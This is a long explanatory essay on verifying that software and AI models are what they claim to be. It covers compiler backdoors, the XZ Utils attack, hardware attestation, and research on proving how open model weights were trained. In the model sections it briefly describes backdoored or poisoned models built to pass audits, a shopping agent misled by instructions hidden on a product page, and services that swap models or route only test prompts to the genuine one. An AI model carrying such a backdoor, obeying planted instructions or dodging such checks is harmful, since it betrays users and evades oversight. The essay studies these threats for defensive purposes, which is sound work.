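If Debian's compiler contained Thompson's backdoor, every rebuilder who used that compiler would produce the same bad binary, and all the hashes would match. In *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), the security expert Bruce Schneier presented David A. Wheeler's defense against this attack, which he said was widely believed to have none.

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of unrelated origin. The second compiler can be slow and crude, as long as it can compile the first one's source code. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* the second compiler, and write *A*(*s*) for the binary that *A* produces from *s*. The procedure is:

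1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *X* = *T*(*s*), is a new copy of the suspect compiler that *A* had no part in making.
2. Compile *s* with *X*, which gives *X*(*s*).
3. Compile *s* with *A*, which gives *A*(*s*).
4. Compare *X*(*s*) with *A*(*s*), bit by bit.

*X* and *A* consist of different bytes because different compilers made them. But if *A* is clean, both carry out the instructions in *s*, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and *X*(*s*) should equal *A*(*s*). If *A* had been Thompson's altered compiler and *T* a clean one, *X* would have had no backdoor, and *X*(*s*) would have been 10,724 bytes long, compared with 12,918 for *A*(*s*).

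A match means that either both compilers are clean or both have the same backdoor, and a shared backdoor is much less likely if unrelated people wrote the compilers. The match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to find out whether it is harmless. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a timestamp, so the method works well only for compilers with reproducible builds.

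### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Someone also had to compile the second compiler. Some programmers avoid this regress by starting from a program so small that a person can check every byte of it.

*Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018) describes an imaginary project of this kind. Its first program, written by hand, only converts typed characters into the bytes they stand for. Given the text `83 F8 12`, it would write the three bytes of the earlier age comparison. A programmer could use it to build a slightly more capable program, use that to build a simple translator for processor instructions, and continue until they had a full C compiler. People can read the source code for every stage, and only earlier stages compile it.

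In 2023, the distribution GNU Guix announced that it could build its packages from a seed of 357 bytes, although a much larger ready-made program still directed the build. Laurent Huberdeau's compiler pnut, which Reproducible Builds described in February 2026, needs only readable source files and a standard Unix shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Several independent shells exist, so a sceptic can repeat the process with more than one and compare the results.

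Go's developers get some of the same protection with less work. Each version of their compiler builds with an earlier version, back to Go 1.4, which was written in C. No version needs to compile itself, so, as Cox explains, a backdoor like Thompson's can't stay hidden within the chain. The user still needs a C compiler to build Go 1.4.

Even a perfect chain from a tiny seed runs on a processor the user cannot inspect, usually under an operating system that came from somewhere else. The later stages also contain millions of lines of source code, and a backdoor visible in that code would survive the whole process.

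### Public logs of releases

Rebuilders check the release that everyone can download. Someone who steals a developer's signing key could sign a special version and send it to a single victim, and the rebuilders would never see it.

A release log makes such an attack harder to hide. The developer enters the hash of every release in a public list that allows additions but no changes or deletions, and users' computers reject any release not on it. A secret version therefore can't be installed unless its hash is on the list, where anyone can see it.

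To make tampering evident, the log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Any change to an old entry changes this final hash. A computer can confirm that an entry is included with one extra hash for each level of pairing, or about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so independent observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

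Google has run a log like this for Go code since 2019. In May 2026, Levsen still listed using logs to share rebuilders' results as future work for Debian. A log doesn't show whether a release is safe, and the developer has to watch it to notice entries someone else made.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools, and most Linux machines have its library, liblzma. In 2021, its maintainer was Lasse Collin, a volunteer in Finland. That October, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small improvement, then kept sending useful contributions. In 2022, other accounts with little or no history elsewhere complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that this was an unpaid hobby project and that he had long-term mental health problems. By early 2023, Tan could change the project's public repository directly, and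 that March Tan began publishing releases.

In February 2024, Tan added files to the repository's tests. They looked like samples of compressed data, some of them deliberately damaged. Such samples are normal in tests because a decompression program has to handle damaged files. Two of the files contained the disguised backdoor. They did nothing on their own, and anyone who built XZ Utils directly from the repository got a program without the backdoor.

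The script that activated the backdoor was only in the release files. Like many older C projects, XZ Utils published each version as an archive of the repository's files, routinely adding some automatically generated build scripts. Debian and other distributions built their packages from this archive. In version 5.6.0, which Tan released on 24 February, the activating script was an altered `build-to-host.m4`. If it detected that a distribution was building a package for PC-type processors, it extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma.

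The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to notify another part of the system at startup, and the library they used for this loaded liblzma. The backdoor then took over a function that OpenSSH used to check keys, which let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on the machine without logging in.

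Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance on a machine running Debian's development version when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. An attempt that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took about 0.8. Freund traced the extra time to liblzma and remembered odd errors that a memory-checking tool had reported a few weeks earlier. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, and distributions quickly withdrew the affected versions. These had reached the development versions of Debian, Fedora and others, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

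Independent rebuilders would not have caught this backdoor. Debian's source for the package was Tan's archive, so honest rebuilders would have produced the same bad binary from it and confirmed that it matched. The documentation of *repro-threshold 0.1.0* links to the XZ case as an example of what the tool cannot fix. Diverse double-compiling and a hand-checked seed would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with the compiler. A release log would not have helped either, since Tan published the bad version openly and everyone received the same one.

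Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, although a person would have had to pick it out from the harmless extras. Such comparisons are laborious on a large scale. In *VCAligner*, a paper that appears in a report by Reproducible Builds, Li, Jiang and colleagues tried to match releases of 2,984 popular Python packages to the exact commits (recorded changes in the repository) they came from. Version labels failed for 15% of the packages, which would have left auditors with more than 10.3 million commits to examine. The researchers' tool compares file contents instead, and reduced that number to under 65,000.

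Distributions could also have built XZ Utils directly from the repository, which would have kept this backdoor out. But Tan had permission to change the repository and could have put the script there. That would have been riskier because anyone could have seen the script, but someone would still have had to read it and realise what it did. Nobody reported the disguised test files, which were in the public repository for five weeks before Freund discovered the backdoor.

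### Software on someone else's server

A user who sends data to an online service never receives the binary that handles it. The operator can publish source code, make the build reproducible and still run a different program on its servers.

Attestation addresses this with a private key that is kept inside the server's chip, where the server's ordinary software cannot read it. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software the server loads and signs a statement containing that hash. The user's device can check the statement before sending any data.

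Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It works roughly as follows:

1. Apple enters the hash of each version of the server software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to examine.
2. A server starts up, and its chip signs a statement that links the hash of the running software to an encryption key held by that server.
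3. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the hash in the log.
4. If both checks succeed, the iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed can read it.

To run a version that secretly stored users' requests, Apple would have to either log that version, where researchers could find it, or subvert the hardware. That constraint is much stronger than a privacy policy. But Apple publishes most of the software as binaries, with source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers often have to work from machine code. Apple also makes the server chips, the phones that check the attestations and the software on those phones. A user who suspects Apple of deception at all these levels gets little reassurance from the scheme.

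Hardware can also provide evidence that a binary was compiled from particular source code. In May 2026, Reproducible Builds described Kettle, a system by André Arko and Amean Asad that compiles programs inside a protected part of a server. The chip signs a record of the source code, the compiler and the resulting binary, so users can trust the chip's manufacturer instead of relying on rebuilders. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus remove the need to trust the manufacturer by using a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler produced the binary from particular source code, as Reproducible Builds reported in February. Thompson's altered compiler could still pass that test, because the proof doesn't show whether the compiler itself had been tampered with.

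When a service's operator buys chips from Intel or AMD, the user's trust is at least split between two companies, the operator and the chip manufacturer. The manufacturer must have designed the chip correctly, kept its signing keys safe and refused any government that asked for a false signature. The chip must also resist physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail by connecting equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which an attacker could use to make false statements about the running software. Both companies treat such attacks as outside what their chips are meant to withstand, but the server's operator, whom attestation is supposed to check, has regular physical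 access to the machine.

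## Whether published weights match their stated training and the model being served

Checking an open model's weights means confirming that they came from the published data and training code, and that a company offering the model online is running them. Reproducible builds and attestation can confirm the equivalent facts about software, but it is much harder to confirm that a model's weights came from the published data and code.

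### What a hash proves

A matching hash shows that nobody altered the weights on their way to the user. Checking it protects users from a poisoned copy of a popular model on a lookalike website, as long as they get the correct hash from somewhere else.

A matching hash doesn't rule out poisoning, though. If the developer secretly trained the model on extra data, the user's copy will still match the developer's. Hashing the training data lets everyone confirm that they have the same dataset, but not that the developer trained the model on it.

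### What users of a fully open model still have to trust

Zingg and colleagues base their analysis on four kinds of adversary. An inference-time adversary can only influence what the model reads, for example by hiding instructions on a product page so that a shopping agent buys a more expensive item. The other three (outsiders, employees and the developer itself) might plant a backdoor. A malicious employee has to get past colleagues' reviews, whereas a malicious developer controls everything and can release a model that passes audits but works against its users, such as an agent that secretly sends their data to the company.

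They argue that openness can help against all four in software, but not in models. Their comparison of what users must trust mainly concerns the malicious developer, and comes to roughly this:

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | The whole of development and service, including later updates | That the weights came from the published data and code, and that the data hides no backdoor | Little in principle; in practice, the dependencies, build tools, signing keys and quality of review |
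| What users can check | Answers to their own prompts, including benchmarks | Also hashes, training code, data and weights; they can repeat parts of the training approximately | Hashes, reproducible builds, the code itself, tests and mathematical proofs about the code |
| What a dishonest developer must evade | Users' suspicions and any required audits | Also inspection of the data, code and weights | Reviewers, tests and scans of the build |

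Users of a fully open model may also have to trust other developers, because closed models often generate part of its training data. Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness makes cheating harder but does not remove the need to trust the developer. A regulator could carefully audit published data and code that the developer never used to train the model.

Anyone with an ordinary computer can rebuild most Debian packages, although users usually don't. Few organisations can afford to retrain a large model, and even they would not get the same weights.

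Deterrence is also weaker, because if someone finds a backdoor in the training data, the developer can plausibly blame an outsider who posted the poisoned text online.

### Why retraining gives different weights

Computers store most numbers in AI training with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it calculates 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

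Graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the hardware. The rounding errors are much smaller than in this example, but each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so differences carry forward. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, the "deterministic mode" in common training software gives repeatable results only on the same machine. Chips also differ in how they generate random numbers and treat values close to zero.

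An auditor who retrains an honest developer's model will usually get weights with a different hash. Accepting a close match instead would leave room for cheating, because a few poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor.

### Replaying parts of the training

Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), accepts approximate matches. During training, the developer keeps a log of intermediate weights, the data used at each step and the settings. A verifier picks a step, loads the weights from just before it and repeats the update. If *θ*ₜ stands for the weights before step *t*, *x*ₜ for the data and *g* for the update rule, the step passes when

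distance(*θ*ₜ₊₁, *g*(*θ*ₜ, *x*ₜ)) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a tolerance for differences between machines. The developer has to store many copies of the weights, and the verifier has to repeat part of the training.

The tolerance is a weakness because different data can produce almost the same update, as *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes. In a model with a single weight, for example, one pair of documents might push the weight up by 2 and 4, and another pair by 1 and 5. The average is 3 in both cases, so a developer could train on the second pair and log the first. An exact match is far less likely with billions of weights, but a near match within the tolerance would still pass.

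Proof-of-learning's inventors tested it on image classifiers. In 2023, all seven of them and Congyu Fang published *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling the method to large models as another unsolved problem. Anyone who relies on it today still has to trust the developer not to forge the training log.

Verifiable training aims to make the replay exact. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the developer calculates at higher precision than necessary and then rounds, which removes most differences between chips. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the developer logs the rounding direction and the auditor copies it. The auditor still has to repeat the whole training run.

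*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the checker's work by having at least two parties run the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation where they disagree and recalculates only that one. The result is reliable if at least one of the parties is honest, but someone has to pay for the training at least twice.

OPEN-1B, a model the company Gensyn released in September 2026, comes from the largest complete training run that outsiders can replay exactly. It has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Gensyn's RepOps library performs every operation in a fixed order, so different makes of chip give identical results. The company published the data, the weights after every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can replay any step on one machine and compare the resulting hash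 with the published one.

This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software, and the run took 27.8 days on 48 high-end processors. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Replaying the whole run on one of those processors would take roughly three years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Together, the volunteers would have to check nearly every step, because each step in the main phase processed about 3,500 documents of average length, and a few hundred poisoned ones could fit into a single step. Later training might weaken a backdoor planted so early or so briefly, but an auditor couldn't count on that.

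Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary. Unless auditors can inspect it or write their own version, they are relying on the company's own tool to check its work. A perfect match also shows only that the developer used the declared data, which could contain a backdoor hidden among its 332 million documents.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a method in which the developer does most of the verification work. The developer's software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, replays a random 1% or so of steps during training, and produces a signed log that outsiders can check with little computation. In tests on models of up to 2.02 billion weights, training with the software took at most 1.19 times as long as training without it.

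If a developer tampers with *k* steps and the software replays 1% of steps at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>.

The chance of detection is about 63% for 100 altered steps and over 99% for 500, but only 1% for a single step. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of data tampering on the scale of known poisoning attacks, but their tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. The practical version also relies on a deliberately obscured program on the developer's own computer. It assumes the developer can't alter or imitate that program, though a company misrepresenting a valuable model would have plenty of time to try.

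### Proving the training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To prove how a model was trained, the developer first publishes commitments to the data and weights, which fix their values without revealing them. The developer then writes each training step as equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them.

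Much of the work is proving that long sums are correct. In a protocol called sumcheck, the verifier sends a random challenge each round, and each round halves the number of terms in question, so a sum of a million terms needs about 20 rounds. A false claim almost certainly fails one of the challenges. The verifier can finish in well under a second, without repeating the training or trusting any hardware.

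The developer's side is far slower, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value in a form that AI chips handle badly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give these costs:

| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
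| VeriLoRA | One step of training a small add-on to a fixed model | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on an auditor's texts | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |

Kaizen would need more than two years to prove as many training steps as OPEN-1B took, even for an image model less than a hundredth of OPEN-1B's size. VeriLoRA handles much larger models, but proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. VeriLoRA also doesn't prove the origin of the fixed base model, which is where a user who distrusts the original developer would expect a backdoor.

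The zkLLMPoT system proves a model's test result instead of its training, which would take more computation to prove. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so nobody can tune the model to them. A backdoored model would still pass if the texts did not contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues also warn against treating the certificate as evidence of where a model came from.

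Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that such proofs are possible for the most advanced models. They acknowledged that no technical means of verifying training yet existed, and that regulators therefore depended on developers' reports.

### Training inside protected hardware

Attested training replaces the mathematical proof with a chip's signature. It works as follows:

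1. The developer loads the training code into a protected part of the machine, and the chip signs a hash of that code.
2. The code records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces.
3. A user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published code, data and weights.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues built a prototype of this kind in *Laminator* (2024), using protected areas of Intel processors. Ordinary processors are too slow to train large models, so *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) leaves the heavy calculation to an unprotected graphics processor and has the protected processor recheck a random sample. Xia and colleagues describe a similar system for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It increased training time by 11% to 36% but, for a model of 14 billion weights, stored 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples.

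According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's graphics processors can now attest to their own state and encrypt the links between them. Zingg and colleagues found that attested training had been shown only for small models and fine-tuning, but they expect this limit to disappear soon.

Attestation is probably the most realistic route for large models because it adds so little work. But as with attestation for servers, users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer may have the physical access that an attack like TEE.fail needs. Outsiders also need the data, code and weights to compare the hashes, so the public gets the full benefit only with fully open models.

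### Testing which model a service runs

Once a developer has published weights, many companies may offer to run them. A company can save money by running a smaller model or by quantising the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits. Customers see only the answers, which vary even when the model stays the same, because models normally generate text partly at random.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the published weights, then measures how similar the answers are. If *S*₁ is the average similarity between two answers from the service, *S*₂ between two from the trusted copy, and *S*₁₂ between one answer from each, the test calculates

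*D* = *S*₁ + *S*₂ − 2*S*₁₂.

With invented values of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, *D* is 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating *D* each time. If the original *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the tester concludes that the service is running something different.

The researchers collected a million answers from five models, including quantised and watermarked versions. With about ten answers per prompt, their best test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and answers from 11 differed detectably from those of the published weights. Some of these mismatches may have had innocent causes, such as different settings.

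*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three resellers of access to closed models, using four benchmarks and eight model configurations. The models one reseller sold as "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both differed from OpenAI's own versions on mathematics and science questions. Testers of a closed model have to use the developer's official service as the reference and trust that it is genuine, whereas testers of an open-weight model can produce the reference answers themselves.

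According to the study, passing the test is weak evidence because the result covers only the prompts tried. A dishonest company could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

### Repeating or proving individual answers

If a model's calculations are exactly repeatable, anyone with the weights can check an answer without statistical tests, by rerunning the request with the random numbers the service disclosed and seeing whether the result is identical. Arun and colleagues found that RepOps, which makes calculations repeatable, added about 60% overhead when running a Llama model with one billion weights. If a service cheated on 5% of requests, 100 random checks would have a 99% chance of catching it. But if it cheated only one customer, someone would have to recheck that customer's requests to detect this.

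Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every answer, and they have become much faster. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a 2,048-token prompt correctly. In 2026, the company Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on a single processor. The systems use different security settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Attestable's reported speed is fast enough for some real services.

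Such a proof shows only that the service used the weights it committed to. Xia and colleagues point out that a company could choose weights that make a nominally large model behave like a much smaller one and still produce a valid proof. If the company publishes its weights, outsiders can check that it committed to those weights. But provers usually work with a quantised copy, so users also need to know how the company made that copy.

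### Running the weights oneself

Users who run the published weights on their own machines don't need these tests. Once they have checked the hash, they know which weights produce each answer, and nobody can replace the model without their knowledge. Any benchmark results they get apply to the model they use.

People who download an open-weight model still need safe software to run it. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found malicious code in the loading scripts of some models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face.

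The main obstacle to running a large open-weight model oneself is hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory, which takes 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use such a model will have to rent the machines or use someone else's service. Those who can afford the hardware no longer have to trust a hosting company, but a backdoor that the developer put into the weights will work just as well on their own machines.

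## Whether enough skilled people look at open code

A reproducible build can prove that a binary came from the published source code, but not that anyone competent has read that code. Public inspection needs people who read the code and can recognise a fault. Researchers can test both conditions for open-source software because most projects keep a public record of every change. The record often shows when a fault was introduced and when it was fixed.

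### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other end sends the message back. OpenSSL's code didn't compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send one character, claim it was 65,535 characters long, and receive about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the server's private key.

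A German doctoral student contributed the OpenSSL feature that contained the Heartbleed bug. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, reviewed the feature and added it to the code on 31 December 2011. The bug, which took a few lines of code to fix, was in OpenSSL's releases for just over two years before it became public on 7 April 2014. About half a million secure web servers were vulnerable at that time.

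Henson was then the only person working full time on OpenSSL, which had more than 450,000 lines of code. The other three core team members were volunteers, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. The developers also earned money by consulting, but clients mostly paid them to add features.

Raymond responded that "there weren't any eyeballs" on this code. That may well be true, but it makes Linus's law hard to test. If every long-lived fault only shows that too few people looked, nothing could count as evidence against the law, and users still can't tell in advance which projects have enough readers.

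Two parties found Heartbleed independently. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it while auditing OpenSSL's source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it while improving a tool that tests servers from the outside, a method that also works on closed software.

Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected projects the internet depends on. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft and Intel, each pledged 100,000 dollars a year for three years. The initiative gave OpenSSL 550,000 dollars and spent another 95,000 auditing its code. It also gave 250,000 dollars to Reproducible Builds.

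Funding for open-source projects is still very uneven. In 2024, the Linux Foundation took in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Most users pay nothing, and AI-generated submissions have since added to maintainers' work.

Overwork may also lead to more faults. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that most of the code changes that contributed to vulnerabilities came from developers with high workloads. But busy developers also write a lot of the code, so the workload may not be the cause.

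### How long vulnerabilities survive

Heartbleed could do unusual damage, but OpenSSL's vulnerabilities typically last much longer than it did. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied thousands of vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue across 11 open-source projects. For each vulnerability, they looked up when developers had last changed the lines that the fix affected, and used a weighted average of those dates to estimate when the vulnerability entered the code.

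They checked this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins were already known. It overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days, although estimates for single vulnerabilities were often wrong by years. These are the results for some of the projects:

| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
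| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| PostgreSQL, a database | 6.4 years | 5.9 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump, a network monitoring tool | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

Heartbleed was in OpenSSL's code for 2.3 years, less than a third of the average for OpenSSL vulnerabilities. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that have been found.

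Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes fit an exponential curve with an average of 1,501 days. On that curve, about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities would disappear each year, however long they had already been in the code. If most vulnerabilities were shallow in Raymond's sense, most would disappear soon after they were introduced, leaving a few long-lived ones. The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed also rose by about 43 days a year.

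The lifetimes depend on more than readers' attention. Projects with older code tend to have older vulnerabilities, and a developer who rewrites a file may remove a fault without noticing it. But vulnerable code tended to be younger than the rest of the code, which the researchers took as evidence that searching for vulnerabilities does some good.

More recent figures for the Linux kernel are no more encouraging. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,464 vulnerabilities that the kernel's developers had listed since they took over the listing in February 2024. The median time from introduction to fix was 5.4 years. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier median of 3.7 years, because the developers now list almost any fix for a weakness, and the researchers counted a vulnerability again for each long-term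 version of the kernel it affected. The times also include delays in carrying fixes back to older versions.

The faults were usually easy to repair, with half of the fixes adding four lines or fewer. But the changes that introduced them were much bigger, with a median of 56 added lines and an average of 575. A reviewer would have had to notice a small mistake in a large, mostly sound change. Przymus and colleagues also found almost no link between a vulnerability's severity and how long it lasted.

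Linus's law holds up better for ordinary bugs. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, an analysis published by an investment firm, collected 125,183 kernel bugs of all kinds. Developers fixed 57% of them within a year, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. Race conditions, which occur only when two operations overlap in a particular way, took longest to surface and lasted 5.1 years on average. One bug in the networking code went unfixed for 19 years, and reproducing it required running a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

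Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, but much of that rise is probably due to gaps in the data. The analysis relies on a tag that developers add to a fix to identify the change that caused the bug, and the tag only became common from about 2013. A bug introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would therefore rarely appear in the data. Bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet are also missing, which inflates the 69%.

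Users run into ordinary bugs, such as crashes, and some report them, so these bugs may surface sooner than vulnerabilities. Many vulnerabilities cause no trouble until someone sends an input no honest user would send, so someone usually has to search for them.

### Experiments with human reviewers

A fault could survive for a long time because nobody looked, or because people looked and missed it. Experiments can distinguish these explanations because the researchers know where the fault is and who has read the code.

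In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a project with thorough reviewers also needs people to check their reports.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 volunteers, most of whom worked in software, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The volunteers didn't know the experiment was about security. Some reviewed code with an SQL injection vulnerability, a textbook fault that lets an attacker type database commands into an ordinary field, such as employee number. The others reviewed code that failed to reject negative numbers, which an employee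 could have exploited. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| No check for negative numbers | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Both faults come from accepting input without checking it, and the same kind of correction would fix either. Reviewers recognised the fault they had learned about. Years of professional experience made no significant difference, but reviewers did better if they reviewed code often or usually thought about security when writing it.

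A second experiment tested how much reviewers' instructions affect what they find. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line code change with two vulnerabilities. One wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break. Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one found the first vulnerability and seven found the second. Of the 41 who were asked only to focus on security, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the code.

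Many of the reviewers therefore knew enough to find these faults but didn't use that knowledge. One who missed the MD5 problem "would assume there would be some separate security assessment". That assumption is particularly risky in open source, where each reader can suppose that someone else has done the assessment.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) drew on interviews with 10 developers and a survey of 182 others. Most worked on software where security mattered, but security was "not a priority during review", according to PortSwigger's *The road to DevSecOps isn’t always the smoothest*.

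The experiments may exaggerate the problem because the volunteers had little at stake beyond a five-dollar donation to charity. But the researchers also made the task easy by giving them a short piece of code that definitely contained a vulnerability, whereas someone inspecting OpenSSL in 2013 had to decide which of its 450,000 lines to read first.

### How many readers it takes

Supporters of public inspection can reply that no single reviewer needs to be good if there are enough of them. If each reader has a chance *p* of spotting a fault, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* readers spots it is

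1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each reader independently has a 2% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one of 100 readers spots it is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%, so many weak reviewers are likely to catch it together. With five readers, the chance is only about 10%. A project with a million users may have only five people who have read a particular file.

Readers' chances are also unlikely to be independent, because programmers learn from similar courses and books. Suppose that half of all faults are of a kind that none of the readers would recognise, and that each reader has a 4% chance of spotting any other fault. The average reader still finds 2% of faults, but adding readers now helps much less:

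| Readers | Chance of finding a fault, if readers are independent | Chance if half of all faults are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A shared blind spot hardly matters with five readers, because they would probably miss the fault anyway, but with 1,000 readers it is almost the only reason they would all miss it. Adding someone from a different background, such as a cryptographer, could then improve the chance of finding the fault more than adding hundreds of programmers.

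Some evidence suggests that reviewers share blind spots. More than two-thirds of the reviewers in the holiday experiment missed the negative-number fault even after the warning. In contests run by the University of Maryland, teams wrote programs and then attacked each other's. Teams often found their own simple mistakes by accident, but rarely noticed that they had misunderstood a security requirement until another team exploited it.

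Research is mixed on whether having more people look at code helps in practice. Braz and colleagues cite several studies that linked more reviewers to better security, and a study of Chromium that contradicts them. The software engineer Robert Glass argued in 2003 that reviewers beyond the first two to four add little. But Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson found in 2020 that bug fixes made up a larger share of the changes in Google's popular open-source projects than in its less popular ones. They took this to mean that popular projects detect bugs more efficiently, although heavier use could explain it without anyone reading more code.

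Telling reviewers what to look for can matter more than adding reviewers. In the password experiment, about 3% of uninstructed reviewers noticed the error log, compared with 46% of those told to focus on security. If reviewers were independent, five with the instruction would have about a 96% chance of catching the fault between them, and it would take about 100 without it to match that. The 3% is one person out of 33, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is very large.

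### Faults that someone hid on purpose

Nobody had tried to disguise the faults in any of these experiments. In the Underhanded C Contest, which started in 2005, programmers competed to write code that looked innocent to a careful reader but did something harmful. The best entries looked like honest mistakes even after someone had found the trick.

The 2008 contest asked for a program that blacked out part of an image but secretly left the hidden part recoverable. A reviewer could understand every line of John Meacham's winning program and still approve it. The program worked on a file format that stores each pixel's brightness as ordinary digits, and it replaced every digit in the chosen area with a zero. A brightness of 255 became 000, and 7 became 0. Both appear black on the screen, but the number of zeros shows which pixels were bright, and that is enough to read blacked-out text.

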